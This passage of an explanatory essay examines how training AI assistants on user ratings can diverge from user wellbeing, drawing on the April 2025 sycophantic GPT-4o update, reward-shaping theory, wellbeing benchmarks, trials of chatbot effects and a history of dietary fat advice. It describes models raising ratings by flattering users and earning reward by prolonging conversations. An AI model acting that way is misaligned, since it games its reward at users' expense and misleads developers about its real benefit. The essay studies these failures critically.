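At first, users benefit as ratings rise, because the model is becoming clearer and kinder. Wellbeing peaks at P = 2. After that, the easy improvements have run out, and the model can raise its ratings further mainly by flattering people. At P = 4 users are only as well off as they were with the original model, and at P = 5 they are worse off. The developer sees only P, so the model appears to have improved throughout.

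Checking the proxy beforehand may not help. Suppose a careful developer first studies existing replies, all of which score between 0 and 2. In that range, higher ratings always go with higher wellbeing, so the study correctly finds that the proxy works. Training then takes the model to 4, outside the range the study covered. To know when to stop, the developer must keep measuring wellbeing itself as the model changes, or at least measure something that doesn't share the proxy's faults.

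Random error does less damage. Suppose a model writes 100 replies to the same message and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The proxy is the true benefit plus an independent random error, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so half the proxy's variance is noise. On average, the winning reply scores about 3.5 above the mean, but its true benefit is only about 1.8 above the mean. Half of the apparent gain is luck, because the top reply out of 100 usually has a favourable error as well as real merit.

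In this case a longer search still helps. The best of 10,000 replies would seem to gain about 5.4 but would really gain about 2.7, so the developer would be overconfident but the user would be no worse off. This result assumes that the judge's errors follow a bell curve. If the judge occasionally makes enormous errors, perhaps because a few replies flatter so skilfully that they get full marks, a long search will tend to find those replies, and training is in effect a very long search.

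OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, which the company began rolling out on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing on 28 April, looks much like the far side of the curve. OpenAI had a sensible reason for adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. In an account quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, it wrote that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". The ratings are less informative about good replies, since a user may give a thumbs-up to an accurate answer or to a compliment. Once a model makes few plain mistakes, giving its ratings more weight probably increases compliments more than accuracy. According to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*, ChatGPT's new memory feature made the effect stronger.

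The A/B tests before launch had the same fault as the training signal. They too measured users' approval, so they could not show that approval no longer reflected benefit. The expert testers who had doubts could have supplied a more independent measurement, but *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI had told them to focus on tone and style and had given them no explicit instructions about sycophancy. They therefore had only an impression to weigh against favourable figures.

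The evidence that users were worse off comes from what the model wrote to them. A few days are too short to show an effect on anyone's life, so the episode can't show where the curve peaks. OpenAI first refined its training techniques and system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts) to steer the model away from sycophancy. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) later introduced benchmarks for emotional reliance and mental health. The company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update to ChatGPT, and it reported 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour it wanted. OpenAI can now consider these test results alongside approval figures, which its testers couldn't do in April, but the company still defines the behaviour it wants.

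### Learning from outcomes that arrive late

Developers could instead train on the outcome itself by asking users, weeks later, how things turned out. Suppose the romance user talks to the assistant on sixty evenings, gets five replies each time, and says at the end, "I wish I'd seen it sooner." The developer then has one piece of feedback on 300 replies, most of which may have been harmless. The other person's behaviour, a friend's advice and a bad month at work also affected the outcome, and the developer saw none of these.

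Averaging over users removes much of the luck, but it takes a great many of them. Suppose one version of an assistant improves life satisfaction by a tenth of a standard deviation more than another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a simple trial needs about 1,570 people on each version. The trial gives the developer a single comparison between two versions, whereas preference training typically uses many thousands of comparisons between replies.

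The people who answer a follow-up may also differ from those who ignore it, and asking means collecting information about users' private lives. To address the privacy objection, Anderson and colleagues want follow-ups to be opt-in and to gather as little information as possible. They want developers to use the answers for evaluation first, and for training only after validating them. They also make the fair point that engagement and retention already shape people's lives without comparable scrutiny, but the new data would still be sensitive.

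Their paper describes three kinds of training signal for effects beyond the next reply, which require very different amounts of resources. Behavioural markers, which require the least, are features of a single reply that psychologists have linked to wellbeing. A judge could check whether the reply helps the user live with ambiguity instead of settling it too early, whether it invites them to consider the other person's point of view, and whether it keeps emotional support separate from agreement. "Waiting is hard, and these messages could mean several things" would do well on the first and third checks, while "They're clearly into you" would fail both.

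Markers are available immediately for every reply, but they are proxies too, so someone has to show that replies with these features leave people better off. Judges must also be able to recognise them. In the expert review of ImpactBench, four or five reviewers rated the same conversations on four metrics from one of its benchmarks. Pairs of reviewers agreed between 44% and 73% of the time, depending on the metric, and they agreed least about whether a reply supported the user's own learning. The automated judge matched the expert majority in 83.3% of cases, which is good, but some of those majorities may have been narrow.

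A marker can also contain a disputed view of wellbeing. In one ImpactBench conversation, a simulated user weighing a job offer grew tired of conditional advice and demanded a definite answer. GPT-5.6 Terra told them to turn the offer down, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues present this as a failure in which the model took over the user's decision. Someone who thinks wellbeing means getting what you want might well have passed the response.

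A more expensive signal comes from a second model, called a value model, that predicts how a conversation will eventually turn out based on what has been said so far. If the predicted chance of a good outcome rises from 40% to 55% after the assistant mentions the friend, the assistant can get credit for that reply the same evening instead of two months later. The developer still needs real outcomes to train the value model, and those come from conversations with earlier assistants. As the new assistant learns to write replies that the value model scores highly, its conversations become less like the ones where the predictions were accurate. The developer who checked the proxy only up to 2 had a similar problem.

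The signal that takes the most resources to collect comes from comparing whole conversations directly and preferring those that end in less regret or greater clarity. The developer no longer has to work out which reply deserved the credit, but has to wait for every outcome. Luck also remains a problem. If the other person turns out to be in love after all, the user will probably look back happily on sixty evenings of empty reassurance, and the comparison will favour an assistant that gave bad advice but happened to be right.

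Anderson and colleagues would combine such signals and keep support, truthfulness, calibrated uncertainty and the user's agency as separate goals. They would also set explicit limits on unjustified agreement and manipulation, so that warmth could not offset either one. Ruan and colleagues want the same kind of rule against compensation. The weights on the goals would vary with the context and the role the user had chosen for the assistant.

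### Why reward shaping cannot choose the target

One mathematical technique can make a late reward easier to learn from without altering what it rewards. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published it in 1999 under the name *potential-based reward shaping*. The developer adds a bonus to the original reward after each reply:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state of the conversation before the reply and s′ is the state after it. The potential Φ estimates how promising a state is, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards. The bonus is therefore roughly how much more promising the conversation is after the reply.

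Suppose γ = 1 and the potential is a judge's estimate, from 0 to 10, of how clearly the user sees their situation. The potential is set to 0 when the conversation ends. In one conversation, the estimate goes from 2 to 6 to 5 before the end, so the bonuses are +4, −1 and −5, which add up to −2. In a better conversation, it goes from 2 to 3 to 9 before the end, so the bonuses are +1, +6 and −9, which also add up to −2. Each intermediate estimate is added once and subtracted once, so the total depends only on the starting estimate.

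The bonuses give the model an early signal of which replies seemed to help, but they can't change which whole conversation gets more reward. If the original reward is the number of thumbs-ups, the best strategy is still the one that collects the most thumbs-ups, however wisely the developer chose the potential. Anderson and colleagues therefore say that shaping helps with credit assignment but not with specification, meaning the choice of what to aim at. The guarantee applies to the best possible strategy, which a real training run doesn't reach, so the bonuses may still affect which strategy the model learns.

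A developer who rewards the estimate itself after every reply, instead of the change in it, loses the guarantee. If a user already sees things clearly and has an estimate of 9, the assistant would earn another 180 points by keeping them talking for twenty more replies, even though they would be better off putting the phone down.

### Two yardsticks and who wrote them

Developers use benchmarks to test models and can also train models to score well on them, so the people who write a benchmark have some influence over the target. Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*. They work for Gloo, a technology company that serves churches and other faith organisations, and for the AI firm Valkyrie Intelligence, with contributors from the Bible publisher Biblica. Gloo directed the research.

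The benchmark covers seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. It has 1,229 questions, of which about 69% have a fixed correct answer. The rest ask for advice, such as whether to pay off debt or save. Language models acting as experts in each dimension mark the replies to these, and a model judging one dimension can also mark a reply to a question from another if it rates the reply as relevant. The score for each dimension is the geometric mean of its marks for correct answers, for advice on its own questions and for relevant advice on questions from other dimensions. The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores.

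The judges mark advice with a list of 25 yes-or-no questions, each with a weight.

| What the judge looks for | Points |
|---|---|
| Agreement with the dimension's principles (three questions) | 12 |
| More compassion than a trained professional would show | 2 |
| Benefit to happiness, health, meaning, character and relationships | 1 each |
| Ten other qualities, such as attention to long-term effects | 1 each |
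| References for facts | 0.5 |
| Concise, actionable, persuasive | 0.25 each |
| Refusal without a reason | −3 |
| Promotion of harmful behaviour | −100 |

About 40% of the available points are for agreement with a dimension's principles, and about 3% are for a plausible lasting gain in the user's subjective wellbeing. Exceptional compassion earns four times as many points as giving references for facts, which is odd given the events of April 2025. A reply also earns one point if it strongly encourages the user to make decisions in line with the dimension. That is unobjectionable for health, but for faith it appears to reward an assistant for urging religious choices.

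There also seems to be an arithmetic error. The positive weights add up to 30.25, but Hilliard and colleagues divide by 32.5 to convert the total to a percentage. If they used the printed weights, a perfect reply would score 93, barely above their threshold of 90 for strong alignment. They describe that threshold as somewhat arbitrary.

None of the 28 models tested reached 90 overall. OpenAI's o3 came first with 72, and the average was 60. Faith was the weakest dimension for every model, with an average of 35. o3 scored 43 on faith, the geometric mean of three scores: 74 for correct answers about world religions, 43 for advice on spiritual questions, and 25 for advice on other subjects that a judge considered relevant to faith. If the benchmark left out faith, o3 would score 78 overall. If it kept faith but used the arithmetic mean across the dimensions, o3 would score 73. The choice of dimensions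 therefore affected o3's overall score more than the choice of formula.

The other six dimensions come from the Human Flourishing Program at Harvard. Its director, Tyler VanderWeele, chose the first five because nearly everyone wants them for their own sake, and added financial stability as a means of sustaining the rest. He regards religious community as a pathway to flourishing, not a main component of it. Hilliard and colleagues added faith after research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture, found that people with an active church life tend to flourish more in other respects.

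That finding is a stronger reason to treat faith as a possible cause of flourishing than to count it as a part, since its benefits to health and relationships already show up in those scores. Hilliard and colleagues also make a better argument, that for many religious people communion with God is central to what a good life means. A single average for all users can't satisfy both these users and those who have good reason to reject faith. Leaving faith out would miss something important for the first group, while including it would lower a model's score for failing to promote something the second group rejects, which Alexandrova calls imposition.

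Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The mix of questions mostly reflects which datasets were available, each question gets a single reply with no conversation, and comparison with human judges is still to come. GPT-4o mini, one of the judges, got only 6% of the fixed-answer questions on character right. It would take a long-term study to find out whether people who follow the advice flourish.

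OpenAI's own measure is narrower and more clinical. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (OpenAI, 2026) presents an open benchmark that the company developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts and released on 23 September. OpenAI says most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies and used broad, predefined criteria. The new benchmark also covers everyday stress, difficult relationships and supporting someone else, which brings it close to the romance user's situation. DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), a machine-written Chinese news item, reports that the benchmark contains 1,215 synthetic conversations and 5,262 weighted criteria, about four per conversation.

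Clinicians are well placed to say what a careful reply to a distressed person looks like, and because the benchmark is open, outsiders can dispute its criteria. But OpenAI also writes the Model Spec, trains the models and chose the experts, so a high score for one of its models mainly shows that the model does what OpenAI and its advisers think is good. Other companies may come to rely on the same judgment. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta, as well as OpenAI, now publish results on OpenAI's earlier medical benchmark, HealthBench. Shared tests make models easier to compare, but they also spread one company's choice of criteria and weights across the industry. As companies compete more on the score, it becomes less safe to assume that the score still reflects good care.

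Outside testers offer a partial check. In August 2026 Transluce, an independent research organisation, published an evaluation of 77 model variants in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users in a mental health crisis. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggled with less clear cases, such as creative writing about suicide. Transluce used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people talk to their assistants to make the simulated users realistic. It also needed special access from those two companies and Google DeepMind to study how the consumer apps differ from the versions that most outside evaluators test.

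## What trials show about AI assistants and wellbeing

Benchmarks score what an assistant writes. To learn whether it leaves people better off, researchers need randomised trials that assign people by chance to different assistants, or to none, and compare how they are doing afterwards. Ruan and colleagues found little research on the causal effect of chatbots on flourishing, and they point out that one 2025 trial comparing text with voice had no group without a chatbot.

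Researchers usually report the results in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely people's scores spread. A gain of 0.2 SD would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th, and a gain of 0.05 SD to about the 52nd.

### Following advice without feeling better

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK adults talk with GPT-4o once for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Even when the stakes were high, more than 60% followed the advice.

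Their wellbeing did not improve as a result. The advice group scored 0.09 lower than the control group straight after the conversation, on a measure that combined ten questionnaires about mood and health. By the follow-up the gap was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. People who followed the advice felt better than people who ignored it, but the same was true of advice about hobbies, so the difference may only reflect what sort of person follows advice.

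A developer could reasonably conclude that uptake of advice is a poor proxy for wellbeing, and that bad advice does a lot of harm because so many people act on it. The results don't show that the advice was useless, because the control group also spent 20 minutes talking to an AI and both groups may have gained equally. Someone who finally sees a doctor about a persistent cough may also be much better off without scoring higher on a mood questionnaire.

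### Warmth over four weeks

Measuring how people's reactions change with use requires more than one conversation. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 UK adults talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the internal activations of Llama-3.1-70B to make five versions with different levels of warmth. The warm versions joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and acted as if they were building a friendship, while the cold ones avoided this.

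After the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, that lead had shrunk to 4 points, while the difference in attachment had grown. People with a warm version were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and by the end of the month they were about 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. Warmth improved mood just after a conversation by 2.5 points on average, but its effect on emotional health after a month was 0.00 SD (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05).

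More than half of the early advantage disappeared within a month, which is direct evidence against relying on ratings from one session. The findings would justify giving more weight to ratings from later sessions, and treating growing attachment without any benefit as a warning sign. They give little reason to penalise warmth itself, because warmth did no measurable harm to emotional health. Of the people who chose to say goodbye to the coldest version at the end, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions.

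Kirk and colleagues also varied the subject of conversation. People who discussed personal and emotional matters for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 SD) than people who discussed UK policy. A comparison with another 1,506 people who had only one conversation suggests that the policy group improved while the emotional group did not change. But the researchers did not assign people at random between the two studies, and they recruited from the general population, not from people in distress. The result therefore does not justify steering unhappy users away from emotional subjects and towards policy.

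### Flattery and the people outside the conversation

A single conversation with a sycophantic assistant can please a user and still lead to worse outcomes later. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with a model that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. On seven-point scales, people with the sycophantic model were 1.03 points more certain that they were in the right and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship than people with the disapproving model. They also rated the model's replies 0.46 points higher for quality and were 0.61 points more inclined to use it again.

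Whether repairing a relationship is good for the user depends on the conflict, though, and the model had only the user's account of it. For someone in an abusive relationship, being less willing to make peace could be an improvement. Cheng and colleagues found larger effects in two experiments with dilemmas adapted from Reddit, where readers had judged the person to be in the wrong. However, participants in these experiments only imagined being that person. When they wrote a message to the other person in the dilemma, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. An apology also benefits the person who receives it, so a developer who rewards apologies is counting other people's interests and should say so.

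The experiments also had no neutral model, so some of the gap may come from the disapproval. They support testing whether an assistant endorses users one-sidedly, for example by failing to consider the other person's point of view, which the sycophantic replies were more likely to do. But they don't justify scoring an assistant by how many of its users apologize.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, added a neutral model and ran a longer trial. In their main trial of 1,364 US adults, most participants had twelve conversations over three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, and the rest had none. The sycophantic version made people feel more understood, and this effect grew over time. But they rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, against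 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 SD. They spent as much time with other people as before, and their mood was no different.

Ibrahim and colleagues think the AI raised the standard by which people judged their friends. If so, developers have a reason to ask about users' human relationships as well as their mood. But every topic was something unwise that the user had done or was considering, so the effect is probably smaller in ordinary use. People can also become less satisfied for good reasons, such as noticing that a friend never listens. Ruan and colleagues point out that the published estimates mostly compare users of the sycophantic model with users of the neutral one, not with the group that had no AI.

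In a separate study, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles for three turns each, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was most useful. This complicates the idea that users should set their own target, because a choice made after three turns is another momentary rating and may differ from the goal the same person would write down with time to reflect.

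People can also rate advice highly without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to an AI, another person or nobody. They judged the AI advisers more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but also more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the groups.

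### Giving up AI, and adding more of it

Most of these trials compare one AI with another, so they can't show whether people would be better off without AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day, and blocked the main services in their browsers. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations (SD) more in the fourteen-day group, and two weeks after the ban ended it was 0.16 SD lower than in the one-day group. The fourteen-day group also saw more people in person. Their emotional state, wider wellbeing and working hours did not measurably change.

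Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Some said that without it they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas, so the assistant may have been replacing small exchanges that kept people in touch. But people who used AI for more of the day did not benefit more from stopping, which fits this explanation poorly. People who had held an account for longer did benefit more.

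*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of Flourish, an app whose chatbot recommends activities such as complimenting someone or having a meaningful conversation. The researchers randomly assigned 486 students at three US colleges to either the app or a waiting list. After six weeks, the students with the app reported more positive emotion than those on the waiting list (0.33 SD), and their loneliness had fallen faster. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change. Several of the favourable results only just reached statistical significance, and because the trial measured so many outcomes, one or two may be due to chance. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third holds shares in it. Since the students on the waiting list got nothing, the same exercises in a paper diary might have worked as well.

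The two trials are compatible if an AI's effect on wellbeing depends on whether it replaces human contact or prompts it, though neither trial tested that directly. They give a developer some reason to have an assistant suggest calling the friend in the romance example, and to check whether users then do, but they don't justify making the assistant worse at recipes. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which daily texting with an AI companion reduced loneliness less than texting with a randomly assigned person, though the human pairs had met briefly beforehand.

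### How the evidence compares with nutrition research

| Trial | AI system | Length | Stayed to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | GPT-4o, May 2024 version | One chat, follow-up after 2–3 weeks | About 95% |
| Kirk and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B, adjusted | 4 weeks | 89% |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | GPT-4o, November 2024 version | 3 weeks | 84% of the AI groups |
| Zhao and colleagues | None during the ban | 2 weeks, follow-up 2 weeks later | 86% of long abstainers, 74% of the one-day group at two weeks |

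Nearly all the outcomes are self-reported, and people can be wrong even about simple things. Two weeks after the ban in Zhao and colleagues' trial, the long abstainers reported using AI much less than the control group did, but usage records from the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference. Similarly, when nutrition researchers compare what people say they eat with the energy their bodies use, they often find that people have left food out.

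AI researchers can tend to measure use well because chat logs can record exactly what an assistant told a user, while nutrition studies often measure diet badly. But AI studies tend to measure wellbeing badly, whereas nutrition studies often measure disease well because researchers can count heart attacks, which don't depend on anyone's opinion.

Participants' expectations can also affect their answers. Ibrahim and colleagues did not tell people which version they had, which is rarely possible in a trial of butter. Zhao and colleagues could not hide the ban, and they paid people $80 for complying with the full two weeks. Anyone who believed a break from AI was healthy might have reported less loneliness for that reason. Giving the control group a one-day ban reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

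Uneven dropout is a concern in the same trial, because about a quarter of the control group had left by the end of the two weeks. Suppose loneliness had fallen by about 0.4 SD more among the controls who left than among those who stayed, and the abstainers who left were typical of their group. A simple comparison of final scores would then show an effect of 0.10 SD even if there was none. But a 0.4 SD difference is large, and the researchers' adjustments for dropout gave similar results, so dropout alone probably doesn't explain the finding.

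Short follow-up is harder to fix. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 32 randomised trials that found short-term relief from depression and anxiety but no significant long-term effect. Most of the trials had no follow-up beyond eight weeks. Heart disease takes decades to develop, so the Women's Health Initiative followed its participants for years. People might also take years to lose the habit of having difficult conversations.

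To study longer periods, researchers usually have to observe people who chose their own habits. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to lower wellbeing through less human interaction, but lonely people may also be more likely to seek an AI companion. Confounding, in which some other difference between people produces the apparent effect, has misled nutritionists before. People who ate more foods rich in beta carotene had less lung cancer, but a large trial found that beta carotene pills increased lung cancer among Finnish smokers.

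AI assistants change more than foods such as butter do while researchers are studying them. Luettgau and colleagues published their results in November 2025, after OpenAI had released GPT-5, and Ibrahim and colleagues ran their trial in 2026 on a model from 2024. Trials that vary one behaviour should stay relevant for longer than trials of a product. Kirk and colleagues placed the typical model of 2025 at 0.28 on their warmth scale, where 0 is Llama's ordinary behaviour and the most engaging version was at 0.5. A developer can place a newer model on the same scale, though people may react differently to warmth from a more capable model.

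### Why small effects need large trials

The number of people a simple trial needs in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the true difference in standard deviations (SD), 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a difference of 0.05 SD, this gives 15.68 / 0.0025, or about 6,300 people per group. That is four times the figure for 0.1 SD, because halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed. If a fifth of participants drop out, the researchers must recruit about 7,800 per group.

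Existing trials are much smaller. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day Google DeepMind trial of relationship advice, planned with 380 people per group to detect a difference of 0.30 SD. A simple comparison of two groups that size would detect a true difference of 0.05 SD only about one time in ten. The estimate would have to be at least 0.14 SD to count as significant, almost three times the true difference, so small trials can exaggerate the small effects they do detect.

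Measuring people before the trial reduces the number of participants needed. If their first and last scores have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first score roughly halves that number, to about 3,200 per group. Kirk and colleagues made this kind of adjustment, which is partly why their estimates were so precise.

An effect of 0.05 SD would be too small to notice in any one person's life, but it could matter across a billion users. Suppose wellbeing follows a bell curve, 10% of users are below a level that causes concern, and an assistant lowers everyone's wellbeing by 0.05 SD. The share below that level would rise to about 10.9%, or roughly 9 million more people. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose similarly argued in the 1980s that a small shift in a whole population's blood pressure can prevent more disease than treating the few people at highest risk.

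The same average could also come from 5% of users losing one standard deviation while everyone else stays the same. Then 50 million people would have a serious loss, and a developer would need a very different remedy, such as recognising who is at risk. Averages can hide such a pattern completely. Kirk and colleagues found no average effect of warmth on emotional health, but they estimated that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one additional person would come to want the AI more while liking it less.

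At the rates Zhao and colleagues paid, a trial with two groups of 6,300 people would cost about $820,000 in participant payments. A company with a billion users would need only about one in 80,000 of them, and Meta has already worked with academics on a study in which people deactivated Facebook and Instagram. But adding participants would only reduce random error. If believing that a new assistant is good for them raises people's wellbeing scores by 0.05 SD, a trial with a million participants would measure that increase very precisely, but the company could still mistake it for a benefit of the assistant itself.

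## Acting on uncertain evidence: the advice on fat and its revisions

A company that runs a year-long trial still has to give its assistant some target during that year. Nutrition scientists had the same problem in the 1960s and 1970s. Heart disease was killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year, and studies that might show whether diet could prevent it were years or decades from finishing.

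### From a "possible means" to a national goal

The American Heart Association's *The Facts on Fats* cites a January 1961 report whose six authors included Ancel Keys, the physiologist who had done most to promote the idea that fatty diets cause heart attacks. The association's first advice was cautious. Time's *Fat in the Fire* quoted it as recommending that people eat less fat "under medical supervision" and replace some saturated fat (high in butter, cheese and red meat) with polyunsaturated fat (high in most vegetable oils). The association called this "a possible means" of preventing heart disease. By the mid-1960s it was advising the whole public to eat less saturated fat and cholesterol.

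The advice rested on a chain of causes. Saturated fat raises blood cholesterol, cholesterol builds up in artery walls, and narrowed arteries lead to heart attacks. Taubes, in *The Soft Science of Dietary Fat* (2001), a critical history, accepts that researchers had demonstrated each link by the 1970s. But nobody had shown that healthy people who ate less fat lived longer. In 1969 a federal panel under Pete Ahrens, a cholesterol researcher at Rockefeller University, reported that it was not known whether changing people's diets had "any effect whatsoever" on heart disease. Two years later a task force estimated that a decisive trial would cost $1 billion. The National Institutes of Health instead paid for several smaller studies, which would take about a decade.

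George McGovern's Senate Select Committee on Nutrition and Human Needs didn't wait for conclusive evidence. Its *Dietary Goals for the United States* (1977) urged Americans to cut fat from about 40% of their calories to 30%, with saturated fat at about 10%. It also set a goal of about 300 mg of cholesterol a day, a little more than one egg contains. The 40% figure came from data on the food supply, which include fat that people trim off and throw away, so nobody knew exactly how much fat Americans were eating.

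The committee's main scientific adviser on fat was Mark Hegsted, a Harvard nutritionist who had co-written a 1967 review paid for by the sugar industry. Hegsted pointed out that nobody had planned the American diet and that its risks were large. He could not identify any risk in eating less meat, fat and sugar, so for him the question was "not why should we change our diet but why not?" The committee had heard mostly from people who agreed with him. In a memoir posted on Food Politics, Hegsted recalled that all the witnesses at its first hearings on diet and disease supported a link to some degree, and that the eventual goals almost duplicated his own testimony.

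Other scientists objected after the goals were published. Ahrens called such advice "premature, hence unwise", and the American Medical Association warned of possible harm. Ahrens's panel had worried that a different mix of fats would change the membranes of every cell in the body. Robert Levy, who ran the federal heart institute, told the committee that high blood cholesterol predicted heart attacks and that diet could lower it by 10 to 15%, but that no trial had yet shown that lowering it reduced heart attacks or deaths. Levy called the benefit "still presumptive" but thought prevention was the best strategy. In a survey of more than 200 scientists in 23 countries, 92% thought they knew enough to recommend a moderate change in diet.

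In a second edition that December, the committee kept its numbers for fat but replaced its advice to eat less meat with advice to choose meats that would reduce saturated fat intake. Three of its senators wanted a bold-print statement beside the goals saying that the value of dietary change remained controversial.

A task force of USDA and HHS scientists drafted the first official edition, published in February 1980, according to the departments' *1980 Dietary Guidelines for Americans*. The task force kept the Senate's advice to eat less fat but left out its percentages. Three months later, the Food and Nutrition Board of the National Academy of Sciences declined to recommend that the general public cut cholesterol to prevent heart disease, or change its intake of fat to prevent cancer. In 1982, another Academy committee recommended cutting fat to 30% of calories to reduce the risk of cancer.

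Members of Congress asked their auditors at GAO how one Academy could give both answers. *National Academy of Sciences' Reports On Diet And Health* (1984) attributed the difference largely to two schools of thought. One wanted dietary advice to be proven safe and effective, as a new drug must be. The other would advise a change if several kinds of evidence pointed the same way, the possible benefit was large and nobody had identified a risk. Scientists had no agreed standard for choosing between these positions, so they made "personal value judgments".

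### How much evidence is enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner had explained in 1953 why such judgments are unavoidable. Evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner's example was that people should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the danger of acting on a wrong conclusion *inductive risk*.

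Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept any hypothesis, because they can report a probability and let others decide what to do with it. Rudner had anticipated this reply, and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.4 has accepted the hypothesis that 0.4 is the right figure. In 2000 Heather Douglas added that scientists also take such risks earlier in their work. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists had to classify borderline growths in slides of liver tissue. The more of these a pathologist calls cancer, the more false alarms there will be and the fewer real dangers will be missed. The choice affects the results before any policymaker sees them. Levy told the Senate that trials of lowering cholesterol had shown a difference only on softer outcomes, and only in studies where people knew which treatment they were getting. Deciding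 whether to count those outcomes was likewise partly a decision about which mistake to risk.

The effect of values is easy to see in a simple rule. Let p be the probability that a piece of advice is right, B the benefit of giving it if it is right, and C the cost if it is wrong, both compared with saying nothing. The expected gain from giving the advice is

pB − (1 − p)C

This is positive when p is greater than C/(B + C). If B = 4 and C = 1, the threshold is 0.2, so the advice can be worth giving even if it is probably wrong. The table shows three advisers who agree that p is 0.4. All the numbers are invented.

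| Adviser's view of a mistake | B | C | Threshold | Decision at p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost harmless | 4 | 0.2 | 0.05 | Advise |
| A moderate cost | 4 | 1 | 0.2 | Advise |
| A serious loss of public trust | 4 | 8 | 0.67 | Wait |

Hegsted's "why not?" belongs in the top row. The Academy scientists who wanted proof were closer to the bottom row, because they feared that people would stop believing scientists if the promised benefits never came. More data might bring p above 0.67 or below 0.05, and then all three advisers would agree. Until then, they can disagree without any of them misreading the evidence. Philip Handler, the Academy's president, made a similar point to Congress when he called the choice a matter of ethics and politics.

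Some of the dispute was about facts, though. Experiments can help show whether a new mix of fats harms cell membranes, and so how large C is. Writing B and C down separately at least lets people see which part of their disagreement more research could settle.

The rule also leaves out the option of giving advice and testing it at the same time. Take p = 0.4, B = 4 and C = 1 again, and treat B and C as amounts per decade. Giving the advice without ever testing it has an expected gain of 1.0 per decade, or 2.0 over two decades. Waiting ten years for a decisive trial gains nothing in the first decade and an expected 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 in the second, because officials would then give the advice only if it was right. Advising at once while running the trial has an expected gain of 1.0 + 1.6 = 2.6, the most of the three.

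That result depends on officials being willing to withdraw advice that fails, and on the advice not spoiling the trial. In the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, which cost $115 million, researchers persuaded men to eat less fat, stop smoking and treat high blood pressure, but many men in the comparison group improved their habits too. The trial found no clear benefit, and it was hard to know how much of that was due to the changes in the comparison group.

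### What the Women's Health Initiative found

The largest trial of a low-fat diet reported its results in 2006, almost thirty years after the Senate's goals. The Women's Health Initiative randomly assigned 40% of 48,835 postmenopausal women to a low-fat diet and the rest to their usual diet. According to *A review of research on the intersection between breast cancer and cardiovascular disease*, the diet group aimed to get 20% of their calories from fat and to eat five servings of fruit and vegetables and six of grains a day. They attended 18 group sessions in the first year and one every three months after that, and were not asked to lose weight.

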